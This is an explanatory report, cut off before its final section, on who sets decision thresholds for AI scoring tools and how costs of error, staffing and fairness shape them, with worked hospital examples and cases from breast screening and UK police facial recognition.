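# Who Sets AI Decision Thresholds: Deploying Organisations, Professional Users and the Final Judgement

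## Decision thresholds and the people who handle them

Hospitals, lenders, police forces and many other organisations use AI systems that give each case a score. The score may estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or that a borrower will default, or it may rate how similar two photographs of a face are. Organisations turn scores into actions by using a decision threshold, the score at which the handling of a case changes. For example, a patient who scores at or above the threshold might get a further test, while a patient who scores below it goes home.

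The same score can lead to different actions depending on the threshold, *t*, which somebody has to choose. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that rates text for risk from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. The strict and moderate platforms would flag a message that scores 45, and the loose one would let it through.

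### An invented example

In an invented example, a hospital tool scores 10,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have.

| Score | Patients | Ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 10% to under 20% | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| 5% to under 10% | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Below 5% | 9,450 | 8 | 0.08% |

The tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often patients turn out to be ill. For example, about 10% of the patients it scores at 10% are ill. As a rough check, the share of ill patients in each row of the table falls within that row's range of scores. The hospital can also use each row as a confidence band, a range of scores whose cases it handles in the same way.

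Here is what the hospital gets at three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Flagged | Ill and caught | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 350 | 78 | 272 | 22 |
| 5% | 550 | 92 | 458 | 8 |

A false alarm, or false positive, is a healthy patient whom the tool flags. A missed case, or false negative, is an ill patient whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% finds 28 more ill patients and adds 172 false alarms, about six for each extra patient found. Lowering it again to 5% finds 14 more and adds 186 false alarms, about thirteen for each.

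Which row is best depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and once that is decided, a short formula gives the threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, insist that the grounds for a threshold should be medical and not statistical. Even then, doctors disagree. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% for a tool that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to guide decisions about advanced surgery. Practice is often cruder. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that people choosing thresholds have generally not worked from how harmful each kind of error is, and that 50% is a common recommendation. In the invented hospital, that threshold would miss at least 50 of the 100 ill patients,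 because only 50 of them score even 20%.

The same errors can sound rare or common, depending on the total they are divided by. At the 10% threshold, the tool flags 272 healthy patients, who make up 78% of all flagged patients but less than 3% of all healthy patients. The gap is far wider in live facial recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a police watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That is about 0.5% of alerts, but 0.0003% of all the faces scanned.

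Those police systems use a threshold of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number measures how similar two pictures are, but people can easily misread it as a 60% chance that they show the same person. Nobody can tell how accurate the alerts are at a given threshold without counting the right and wrong ones.

A risk category, finally, sorts decisions where a confidence band sorts cases. It groups decisions by how serious an error would be. A hospital might use one tool both to choose patients for a biopsy and to choose patients for a reminder letter. The scores and bands could be identical, but a mistaken biopsy does more harm than a mistaken letter, so the two decisions belong in different risk categories and call for different thresholds. (Doctors also call a patient above the threshold "high risk", which is a statement about that patient and has nothing to do with the category.)

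### Labelling, deferral and automatic action

Suppose the invented hospital settles on 10%. It still has to decide what happens to the 350 patients above the line. If the software writes "high risk" in the patient's record and leaves the rest to whichever doctor opens it, 10% is a labelling threshold. If it puts the patient in a clinician's queue, 10% is a deferral threshold, since deferral means passing a case to a person. If it books a scan with nobody looking first, the threshold is automatic. Real hospitals mix these. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) run such tools at a children's hospital in Toronto. In *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, they give re-ordering a radiology queue as an action that can follow directly from the output, but they expect that many models will only inform users, who then apply their own clinical judgement.

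A threshold that only labels matches does not stop an operator from choosing one below it. South Wales Police's software ranked a man 32nd in a list of possible matches for a stalking suspect, with a score of 37.3%. According to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, a match needed a score of 70% to count as reasonable. The operator picked him out anyway, and officers arrested him. The Chief Constable later settled the unlawful arrest claim.

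Deferral thresholds determine how much human attention a case gets. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises a trial in which any scan above a preset score went to a meeting of radiologists, even if none of them had selected it. MASAI, a Swedish trial, used the score to assign readers, with one radiologist reading scans scored 1 to 9 and two reading those with the top score of 10.

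DERM, skin-cancer software from the company Skin Analytics, combines deferral with automatic action. An NHS dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM identifies as cancerous or pre-cancerous, according to *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. For benign lesions, Skin Analytics states that the software may discharge the patient autonomously. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that a hospital site can move to autonomous use once it has confidence in its local arrangements, but that patients with black or brown skin should still get a second read while evidence accumulates. A site can therefore make a deferral threshold automatic without changing its value, and the same value can lead to automatic discharge for one patient and a second read for another.

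Cases below the threshold are easy to overlook. If the invented hospital sends its 350 flagged patients to a clinician and takes no further step with the other 9,650, including 22 who are ill, it has a deferral threshold for the first group and an automatic one for the second.

### What each party can see and change

Five parties have a stake in a threshold, and the British police search of custody photographs involves all five. Officers compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million images in the Police National Database.

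| Party | In the police search | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: develops or sells the system | Cognitec, a German company | The model and its test results; seldom the outcome of a case | The model, and so what a given score means |
| Deploying organisation: puts it to use | Police forces, with national bodies above them | Numbers of alerts, and outcomes if it records them | The threshold, the staffing and the instructions |
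| Professional user: makes or signs the decision | Trained operator, then investigating officer | The flagged case and the evidence around it | The decision in that case |
| Regulator: enforces the rules | Information Commissioner's Office, for data protection | What organisations disclose or it demands | The conditions of use |
| Affected person | Whoever is in the photograph | The outcome; often not the score | Nothing directly, but can complain or sue |

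Suppliers can still affect a threshold's results after the sale, by updating the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of the same mammogram software. The older one gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. A clinic that calls in a second reader at a score of 10 would therefore get different results after the update, even if it kept the same threshold.

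The deploying organisation is best placed to see the trade-off between catching more patients and raising more alerts, provided somebody lays it out. Yan and colleagues show the clinical team the number of alerts, hits and misses at several candidate thresholds before the team chooses one. In their example project, a threshold of 0.586 produces 72 alerts and catches 39 of the 205 patients who have the outcome. Lowering it to 0.192 catches 154 of them but produces 494 alerts.

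The professional user can override the system by departing from what it indicates. Doing so sensibly requires knowing what the output means, and some users do not. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not realise that a match from a search of stored photographs was intelligence, which needs further enquiries, and not evidence. This is according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account.

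Regulators can be unaware of problems in the systems they oversee. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said that the office had only just learned of bias in the police algorithm, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, complained at the time that people in the affected communities had not heard about it either. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government announced plans for a new independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

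### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility means carrying out the task, accountability means having to explain a choice and answer for it, and liability means owing legal compensation. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, similarly links accountability to giving reasons for decisions and doing better after a bad outcome, and liability to adverse legal consequences.

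One arrest shows how the three differ. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his Southampton home and held him for nearly ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the national search had matched him with footage of a man who, Choudhury said, looked ten years younger. Thames Valley Police said that the arrest rested on the investigating officers' own visual comparison after the match. Those officers were responsible because they compared the two faces and made the decision. The question of liability concerns the force, from which Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, equality and human rights law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.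 The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful.

Accountability for the threshold lies with the national bodies that chose it, not with the officers who compared the faces. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system produced more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of lost leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. A higher threshold might or might not have kept Choudhury's photograph off the list. The council and the Home Office refused to say what the threshold now is. By contrast,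 the government's table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.64 for its camera deployments at the port of Holyhead.

Similar gaps exist outside policing. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that in American medicine it is unclear who should set the rules, who should validate the models and who should pay when things go wrong. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks public bodies to name a person for each of three jobs: acting on an AI system's outputs, monitoring its performance and governing its data. The list is sound, but it omits choosing the threshold.

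### One value for many cases

An organisation sets a threshold once and applies it to many cases, and whoever sets it is usually not the person who signs each decision. British police forces run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against the national database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm. An operator and then an investigating officer must review any match by eye, but neither chose the threshold that determines which matches they see.

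The person who sets a threshold and the doctor who applies it have different information. Whoever chooses 10% rather than 20% for the invented hospital can see that this finds 28 more ill patients and produces 172 more false alarms, but never meets a patient. The doctor who signs a referral meets the patient, whose score is perhaps 12%, and may learn things that the tool has no data on, but cannot tell from one patient whether 10% is a sensible threshold.

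Van Calster and colleagues point out that the weight of each kind of error may vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences, the healthcare system and even the clinician. A single threshold cannot reflect these differences, so professional users have to correct for them by overriding the system. Doctors in a hospital that shows them only the flagged cases can recognise some of the 272 false alarms and send those patients home, but they never see the 22 ill patients the system did not flag. A threshold of 5% would flag 14 of those 22, but doctors can seldom change the threshold.

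## How the costs of error set a threshold for each risk category

The formula for setting a threshold from the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues count it among the most important advances in medical decision-making, but add that doctors have not used it widely.

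### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*, and a doctor can treat or not treat. Two quantities matter.

- *B*, the benefit of acting rightly, is how much better an ill patient fares with the treatment than without it.
- *H*, the harm of acting needlessly, is how much worse a healthy patient fares with the treatment than without it.

The patient is ill with probability *p* and healthy with probability 1 − *p*. Treatment therefore brings an average gain of *p* × *B* and an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The doctor should treat when the gain is larger:

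*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *H* and *B* are equal, the threshold is 50%. If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Van Calster and colleagues apply this to ADNEX, an ovarian tumour tool for which clinicians proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. The usual recommendation is 10%, which treats the benefit of a needed operation as nine times the harm of a needless one. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19, and 40% implies a ratio of 1.5.

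A 10% threshold allows up to nine needless operations for each needed one among patients whose risk is right at the threshold, but the average across all patients above it can be far lower. Among 894 women in a validation study, those above the 10% threshold included 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, or about 0.4 needless operations for each needed one.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimated the ratio for ADNEX in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a woman whose cancer the model misses, 15% for one whose cancer it catches and 5% for one who has a needless operation. *B* is 95 − 15 = 80 and *H* is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. The estimate is rough because it counts a wound that reopens after surgery the same as a death. If missed cancers kill a larger share of the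 women they harm than needless operations do, the right threshold is lower.

A more effective treatment lowers the threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only at a heart-attack risk of 10% or more, where it prevents at least as many heart attacks as it causes side effects. If the drug prevented one heart attack in five, the threshold would fall to 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a multiplier for the patient's own values, so the threshold doubles for someone who minds the side effect twice as much as the heart attack.

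Djulbegovic and colleagues say doctors have resisted the model because its thresholds look implausibly different from those at which they actually treat. One explanation for the difference is that people do not simply maximise expected value, and may for instance give extra weight to decisions they would regret. Another is that analysts have misapplied the formula or left patients' values out of it. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows that doctors' habitual thresholds are better than the model's.

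The formula also works only if the score is a true probability. In the validation study, 23% more tumours were malignant than ADNEX had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues found that with a ratio of nine to one, the best threshold on those data was 6%, not the 10% given by the formula. A hospital that copies a threshold from the literature without checking calibration on its own patients may be applying a ratio it did not choose.

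Each choice between neighbouring actions needs its own threshold. Pauker and Kassirer derived two for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test if it is between them.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way to compare thresholds on real counts of patients. It equals the true positives (ill patients flagged) minus the false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold:

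Net benefit = true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one true positive. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients, but whole counts are easier to follow for the invented hospital. Each row of the table uses a single weight to compare the three thresholds.

| Weight of one false alarm | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
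|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 of a true positive | **67.9** | 63.7 | 44.7 |
| 1/9 of a true positive | 41.1 | **47.8** | 38.9 |
| 1/4 of a true positive | −22.5 | 10.0 | **25.0** |

At a weight of 1/9, the 10% threshold, with its 78 ill patients found and 272 false alarms, is worth as much as finding 47.8 ill patients with no false alarms. This weight makes up to nine false alarms acceptable for each extra patient found. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% adds only about six false alarms per extra patient found, but lowering it again to 5% adds about thirteen, so 10% is the best choice.

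At a weight of 1/4, the 5% threshold has a negative net benefit, so it is worse than switching the tool off, which flags nobody and has a net benefit of zero. Flagging all 10,000 patients is worse than any threshold in the table, with a net benefit of −1,000 at a weight of 1/9.

Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing a model with both treating everybody and treating nobody, across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. These comparisons can show that a model adds little. In the ovarian study, where nearly half the women had cancer, giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of about 383 at a weight of 1/9. ADNEX reached about 396, a gain of 13.

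### Value choices inside accuracy and the Youden index

When developers let a statistical formula choose the threshold, the formula makes the value choice for them.

Maximising accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, treats every error as equally bad. The invented tool makes 150 errors at a threshold of 20%, 294 at 10% and 466 at 5%. Flagging nobody makes only 100 errors, so a hospital that maximised accuracy would switch the tool off. It would then classify about 99% of its patients correctly but miss everyone who was ill. The effect is milder but still serious for ADNEX, where cancer is common. Wynants and colleagues found that a threshold of 31% gave the fewest errors on their data, but it missed 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at their cost-based threshold of 6%.

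The Youden index is sensitivity (the share of ill people flagged) plus specificity (the share of healthy people not flagged) minus one. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes it as a widely used criterion that implicitly gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. This is true of the two rates but misleading about individual patients. In the invented hospital, missing one of the 100 ill patients lowers sensitivity by 1/100, while flagging one of the 9,900 healthy patients lowers specificity by 1/9,900. The index therefore weights a missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, and with calibrated scores the best threshold would be 1%, the share of patients who are ill. If half the patients were ill, the weights would be equal and the best threshold would be 50%. The ratio depends only on how common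 the disease is, not on how much harm either error does.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated using an AI model to remove low-risk mammograms from radiologists' workload. They used 114,229 past scans, of which 864 were from women with cancer. The Youden index gave a cut-off score of 0.20. This would have spared radiologists 75% of the scans, but the discarded scans included 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141. The index weighted missing one cancer the same as reading 131 healthy scans, only because there were 131 healthy scans for each cancer.

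The researchers compared this with a cut-off chosen so that the total number of missed cancers would not rise. That cut-off, 0.05, would have removed 36% of the scans, including 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. The total stays level only if radiologists, with fewer scans to read, find 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in the remaining scans. Bernstein and colleagues call the 30% figure hypothetical. If the true figure were 10%, the 0.05 cut-off would still lead to about 17 more missed cancers than ordinary practice.

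Thresholds that come straight from data are also unstable. Wynants and colleagues point out that another sample from the same population can produce a different "best" value, especially when the sample is small.

### Limited staff time

The cost-based threshold may flag more cases than staff can review. *Partial VOROS* (2025) expresses this limit as a cap on all alerts, true and false together. If the invented hospital has staff to see only 150 flagged patients, it has to use a threshold of 20%, however bad it considers a missed case. It might consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm but lack the staff to act on that view, and an outsider might infer from the 20% threshold that it considers a missed case only four times as bad. The staffing limit reduces net benefit from 47.8 to 38.9, a loss equivalent to finding about nine fewer ill patients.

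Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable with limited capacity the realised net benefit. Their example is a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists for specialists are long, a false alarm also delays treatment for somebody who needs it. This is a reason to raise *H*, the harm assigned to a false positive, and with it the threshold.

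Filling every available slot is not always best either. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records from eight New York hospitals. It simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients in a shift and can check only some of them. A flagged patient had a 60% chance of prompting a check and an unflagged one a 10% chance. When more patients prompted checks than the assistant could see, the simulation chose among them at random. Under those conditions, flagging more people lets lower-risk patients take slots from higher-risk ones.

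For one of the two models, the best policy was to flag only about the top 8% of patients when slots were few, and enough patients to fill the slots when there were more. Fixed rules that flagged the top 20% or the top 40% lost up to 40% of the timely treatments that the best threshold achieved. The size of that loss is uncertain because the 60% and 10% came from consulting a clinician at the hospitals, not from measurement. The simulation also assumed that a false alarm did no harm beyond using up a slot, which is reasonable for a bedside check but would not be for surgery.

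A deploying organisation would benefit from recording both the threshold that its costs of error support and the threshold that its staffing allows. Otherwise, people can mistake a threshold set by a staff shortage for a medical judgement.

### Grading thresholds by stakes

The seriousness of a decision does not determine its threshold on its own, because the formula depends on the ratio of the costs of error. Wynants and colleagues say that surgery usually needs a higher threshold than a scan, because needless surgery does more harm. But a high-stakes decision needs a low threshold if the worst error is missing a cancer, and a high one if the worst error is jailing an innocent person.

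A grid of thresholds therefore needs a column for each direction. The ratios below are invented. Each cell gives the resulting threshold and what the organisation would have to justify.

| Risk category | A missed case is the worse error | A needless action is the worse error |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2 to 1) | 33%. Why the two errors differ at all, for example in sending reminder letters | 67%. Why the people passed over lose little, for example when a filter hides spam |
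| Medium (5 to 1) | 17%. That staff can handle the extra alerts, for example for follow-up scans | 83%. That losses from missed cases are tolerable, for example when a bank freezes a card |
| High (19 to 1) | 5%. The harm to as many as 19 people for each one helped, for example in cancer surgery | 95%. That scores near the top are well calibrated, and that the action is acceptable at all when one borderline case in 20 is wrong |

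More serious errors do raise the confidence needed to act automatically rather than ask a person, because a review takes about the same time however serious the error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent built on a language model that can carry out its own decision or pass it to a human. Each review costs some labour, but a wrong action costs more. The agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with asking as the action. If a review costs £5 and an error £50, the agent needs to be 90% sure before it acts alone. If an error costs £500, it needs to be 99% sure.

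Published examples of graded thresholds vary widely in how well founded they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as an illustration, that a medical agent should hand over when its chance of success falls below 90%, and a summarising agent when it falls below 50%. The 90% threshold implies that a medical error is only ten times as costly as a review, which is hard to believe of an error that injures someone. A ratio of 1,000 would require 99.9% certainty, and checking that takes thousands of cases, because a perfectly calibrated agent would be wrong only once in every thousand.

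*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests its confidence thresholds. It sorts 15 permissions that an agent might request into three risk tiers, with the most restricted tier requiring the most confidence. The study compared six settings, two with a single threshold for all tiers and four with thresholds graded by tier. It recommends 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, from the most restricted tier to the least. The tests support these values as the best of the six settings, but the study did not derive them from the cost of wrongly granting or refusing a permission.

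Medicine has a similar mix. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* set a range of 5% to 30% in advance for sending a cell sample to an expert or for further tissue tests. This range assumes that a missed cancer is between 19 times (at 5%) and 2.33 times (at 30%) as bad as a needless referral. For patients who have had a blood clot, many guidelines grade the five-year risk of another as low at 3% or less, intermediate at 15% and high above 30%. Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated those values. In heart disease, American cardiology bodies lowered the usual threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and a federal task force then raised it. Wynants and colleagues cite later analyses of harms and benefits that found the raised threshold still too low. Of these values, only the 6% for ADNEX has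 a visible calculation from harm and benefit, and the inputs to that calculation are estimates.

The cost ratio also affects whether a second opinion can change the decision. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) combined an AI model's estimates with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays, and tested thresholds of 1/2, 1/6 and 5/6 based on illustrative costs. Although the radiologists knew things that the model did not, at a threshold of 5/6 their reading was not enough to move the combined estimate across the threshold in about 97% of the cases where they disagreed most with the model. An organisation that wants its professional users to contribute to decisions should check whether their judgement can change the outcome at its chosen threshold.

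### One threshold or several for different groups

A single threshold can give groups different error rates even when the scores are equally reliable for each group. Suppose the invented hospital's patients fall into two groups of 5,000. In each band of scores, the same share of patients is ill in both groups. But 120 of the 150 patients who score 20% or more belong to group A, while the ill patients in the lower bands are split evenly between the two groups.

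| At a 10% threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 65 | 35 |
| Ill patients missed | 11 (17%) | 11 (31%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 166 (3.4%) | 106 (2.1%) |

An ill patient in group B is nearly twice as likely to be missed as one in group A, and a healthy patient in group A is more likely to have an unnecessary test than one in group B. Fewer of group B's ill patients have high scores, so the same threshold identifies a smaller share of them, even though the tool does not rate anyone unfairly in this case.

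The argument for a single threshold is that a score of 7% means the same risk in either group, so patients with that score have the same prospects of benefit and harm. If the hospital lowered group B's threshold to 5%, a patient who scored 7% would get a scan in group B but not in group A. The hospital would find seven more ill patients but add 93 false alarms, about thirteen for each extra ill patient found. If finding one ill patient is worth nine false alarms, the change would lower the hospital's total net benefit by 3.3.

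An ill patient in group B could reasonably reply that what a score means on average is little comfort when they have a 31% chance of being missed, compared with 17% for an ill patient in group A. The scores may also be less fair than they look. If doctors have tested group B less often, the records understate how many of its members are ill, and a calibration check that uses the same records will not reveal the problem.

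Two arguments for separate thresholds are consistent with the formula. The first applies when the same score means different things in different groups, as with the police face search that produced more false matches for women and Black people. A single cut-off score then amounts to a different threshold for each group. Setting separate cut-offs can restore equal treatment, though recalibrating the scores does so more directly when they are probabilities. The second argument applies when the harms differ. If surgery is more dangerous for frail patients, *H* is larger for them and the threshold is higher. Wynants and colleagues allow for thresholds specific to subpopulations for this kind of reason.

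Using separate thresholds to equalise error rates is more contentious when neither of those reasons applies. In the example, lowering group B's threshold to 5% cuts its missed cases to 11% but raises its false-alarm rate to 4.0%, above group A's 3.4%. Group B, which previously had more missed cases and fewer false alarms than group A, now has a lower rate of missed cases and a higher rate of false alarms. The hospital could also narrow the difference in missed cases by raising group A's threshold to 20%, but it would then miss 38% of that group's ill patients and help nobody in group B. Anyone who argues for equal error rates therefore has to say which errors should be equal, and whether it is acceptable to make one group worse off to equalise them.

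A hospital can check some of this by plotting calibration separately for each group, as Van Calster and colleagues do for women before and after menopause, and by asking whether treatment helps or harms the groups differently. If neither explains the gap, the hospital has to decide whether finding seven more ill patients in group B justifies 93 more false alarms there. The formula doesn't help with that decision, because it counts every ill patient alike.

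## How confidence bands decide which cases a professional sees

An organisation that sets two thresholds gets three confidence bands and can give each a different amount of human attention. The usual aim is to let the system handle the cases it will probably get right and to send the rest to people.

### Score and confidence

A score is how likely the patient is to have the disease, and confidence is how likely the system is to be right. If a well-calibrated tool labels patients "ill" at a score of 50% or more and "healthy" below that, a patient who scores 3% gets the label "healthy" with 97% confidence, and one who scores 97% gets "ill" with the same confidence. Confidence is lowest at a score of 50%. Sorting by score puts the patients most likely to be ill at the top of the list, whereas sorting by confidence puts the clear cases at the top, ill or healthy, and the doubtful ones at the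 bottom.

A language model's confidence score may have no fixed relation to any probability. If prompted, the model gives a score from 0 to 100 with its answer, but it generates that score as text, just as it generates the answer. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether the score behaves like a probability.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for handing cases over in 1970. Acting on a wrong answer costs 1, acting on a right answer costs nothing, and a review costs *d*. If the most probable answer has probability *q*, acting on it costs 1 − *q* on average. A review is cheaper when *d* is less than 1 − *q*, so the system should defer when

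*q* < 1 − *d*

If *d* is 0.1, ten reviews cost as much as one error, and the system should defer whenever its top probability is below 90%. With two possible answers, a person sees the patients who score between 10% and 90%, and the system handles the rest. If *d* is 0.2, the range narrows to between 20% and 80%. If *d* is 0.5, nobody gets a review, because the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time. The agent that had to be 90% sure when a review cost £5 and an error cost £50 was following Chow's rule with *d* at 0.1.

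*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *d* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether a probability is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%. The two points are compatible because an error in the probability does harm only if it moves a case across a limit. Accuracy therefore matters most close to the limits.

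Medical errors are seldom equally harmful, so a hospital needs the more general rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), which defers a case when the expected loss from acting is at least the loss from a review. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed case, 1/9 for a false alarm and 0.05 for a review. If a patient is ill with probability *p*, closing the case has an expected loss of *p*, so the hospital should close cases below 5%. Treating the patient without a review has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)/9, which is less than 0.05 only when *p* is above 55%. A person should therefore see the patients whose probability of illness is from 5% to 55%.

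That assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers' own mistakes add an average of 0.03 to the cost of each review, the range shrinks to between 8% and 28%.

### Three bands in the invented hospital

The invented hospital might close cases that score below 5%, send those from 5% to under 20% to one reader, and send the rest to two readers.

| Score | Who reads the case | Patients | Ill | Readings |
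|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | Two readers | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| 5% to under 20% | One reader | 400 | 42 | 400 |
| Below 5% | Nobody | 9,450 | 8 | 0 |

Professionals read 550 cases and get the chance to find 92 of the 100 ill patients. No professional ever sees the other eight. Those eight misses follow from where the hospital put the lower limit, not from anyone's reading. Better training or a third reader would not find any of them, and neither would an audit of the readers' work, because there is no reading to audit. (Who is liable for them is a separate question.)

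Readers also miss ill patients. If two readers each catch 90% of the ill patients they read, make errors independently, and can each send a patient for treatment, together they would miss about five patients, fewer than the eight whose cases never reach them. The same assumptions can be used to estimate how much extra reading it takes to catch one more ill patient.

| Extra reading | Readings added | Ill patients found | Readings for each |
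|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader in the top band (already in place) | 150 | 4.5 | 33 |
| Second reader in the middle band | 400 | 3.8 | 106 |
| One reader in the bottom band | 9,450 | 7.2 | 1,300 |

A hospital could reasonably decide not to have the whole bottom band read, because finding one ill patient would take 1,300 readings. That figure is an average, though, and most patients in the band have almost no risk. Among those who score just under 5%, about one in 20 is ill, and a reader would find one for every 22 readings. It therefore makes more sense to consider lowering the limit a little than reading every case.

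### Ruling out mammograms

Bernstein and colleagues built their framework to help breast-screening services set this lower limit. It has three ways of counting the cancers among the scans that the AI model removes. The gross count includes all of them. The net count leaves out those that radiologists had missed anyway. The adjusted count then subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists might find among the remaining scans, now that they have fewer to read. Dividing each count by the number of scans removed gives a false omission rate, the chance that a removed scan belongs to a woman with cancer.

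At the cut-off of 0.05, the removed scans include 49 cancers, a gross rate of 0.12%. Excluding the 19 that radiologists had missed leaves 30, a net rate of 0.07%. The adjusted rate depends on the 129 cancers that radiologists had missed among the scans the model keeps. Radiologists would have to find 23% of these to make up for the 30 lost, somewhat less than the researchers' hypothetical 30%. Readers can use the published counts to repeat the calculation for other cut-offs.

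| Cut-off | Scans removed | Caught cancers lost | Missed cancers still in the pile | Share radiologists must newly find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At 0.20, the cut-off from the Youden index, no improvement in radiologists' reading could make up for the cancers lost.

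Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists might find more of the cancers they now miss, because they would have fewer scans to read, a larger share of those scans would show cancer, and they would know that the software had kept them. Knowing that the software had kept a scan could also introduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even against other evidence. The share of scans with cancer would rise only from about 7.6 to 11.1 per 1,000, which seems a small change to produce the 23% that the 0.05 cut-off needs. The researchers propose measuring the effect by having radiologists read scans with and without the software at several cut-offs.

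One benefit of the 0.05 cut-off is that it would have spared 2,444 healthy women the extra tests that radiologists had called them back for, although radiologists might call back more of the women who remain. The counts come from one site, with a year of follow-up and no breakdown by age or breast density. Even if the total number of missed cancers stayed the same, 30 women whose cancers a radiologist had caught would instead get an all-clear, while others would be diagnosed earlier.

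### Learning to defer

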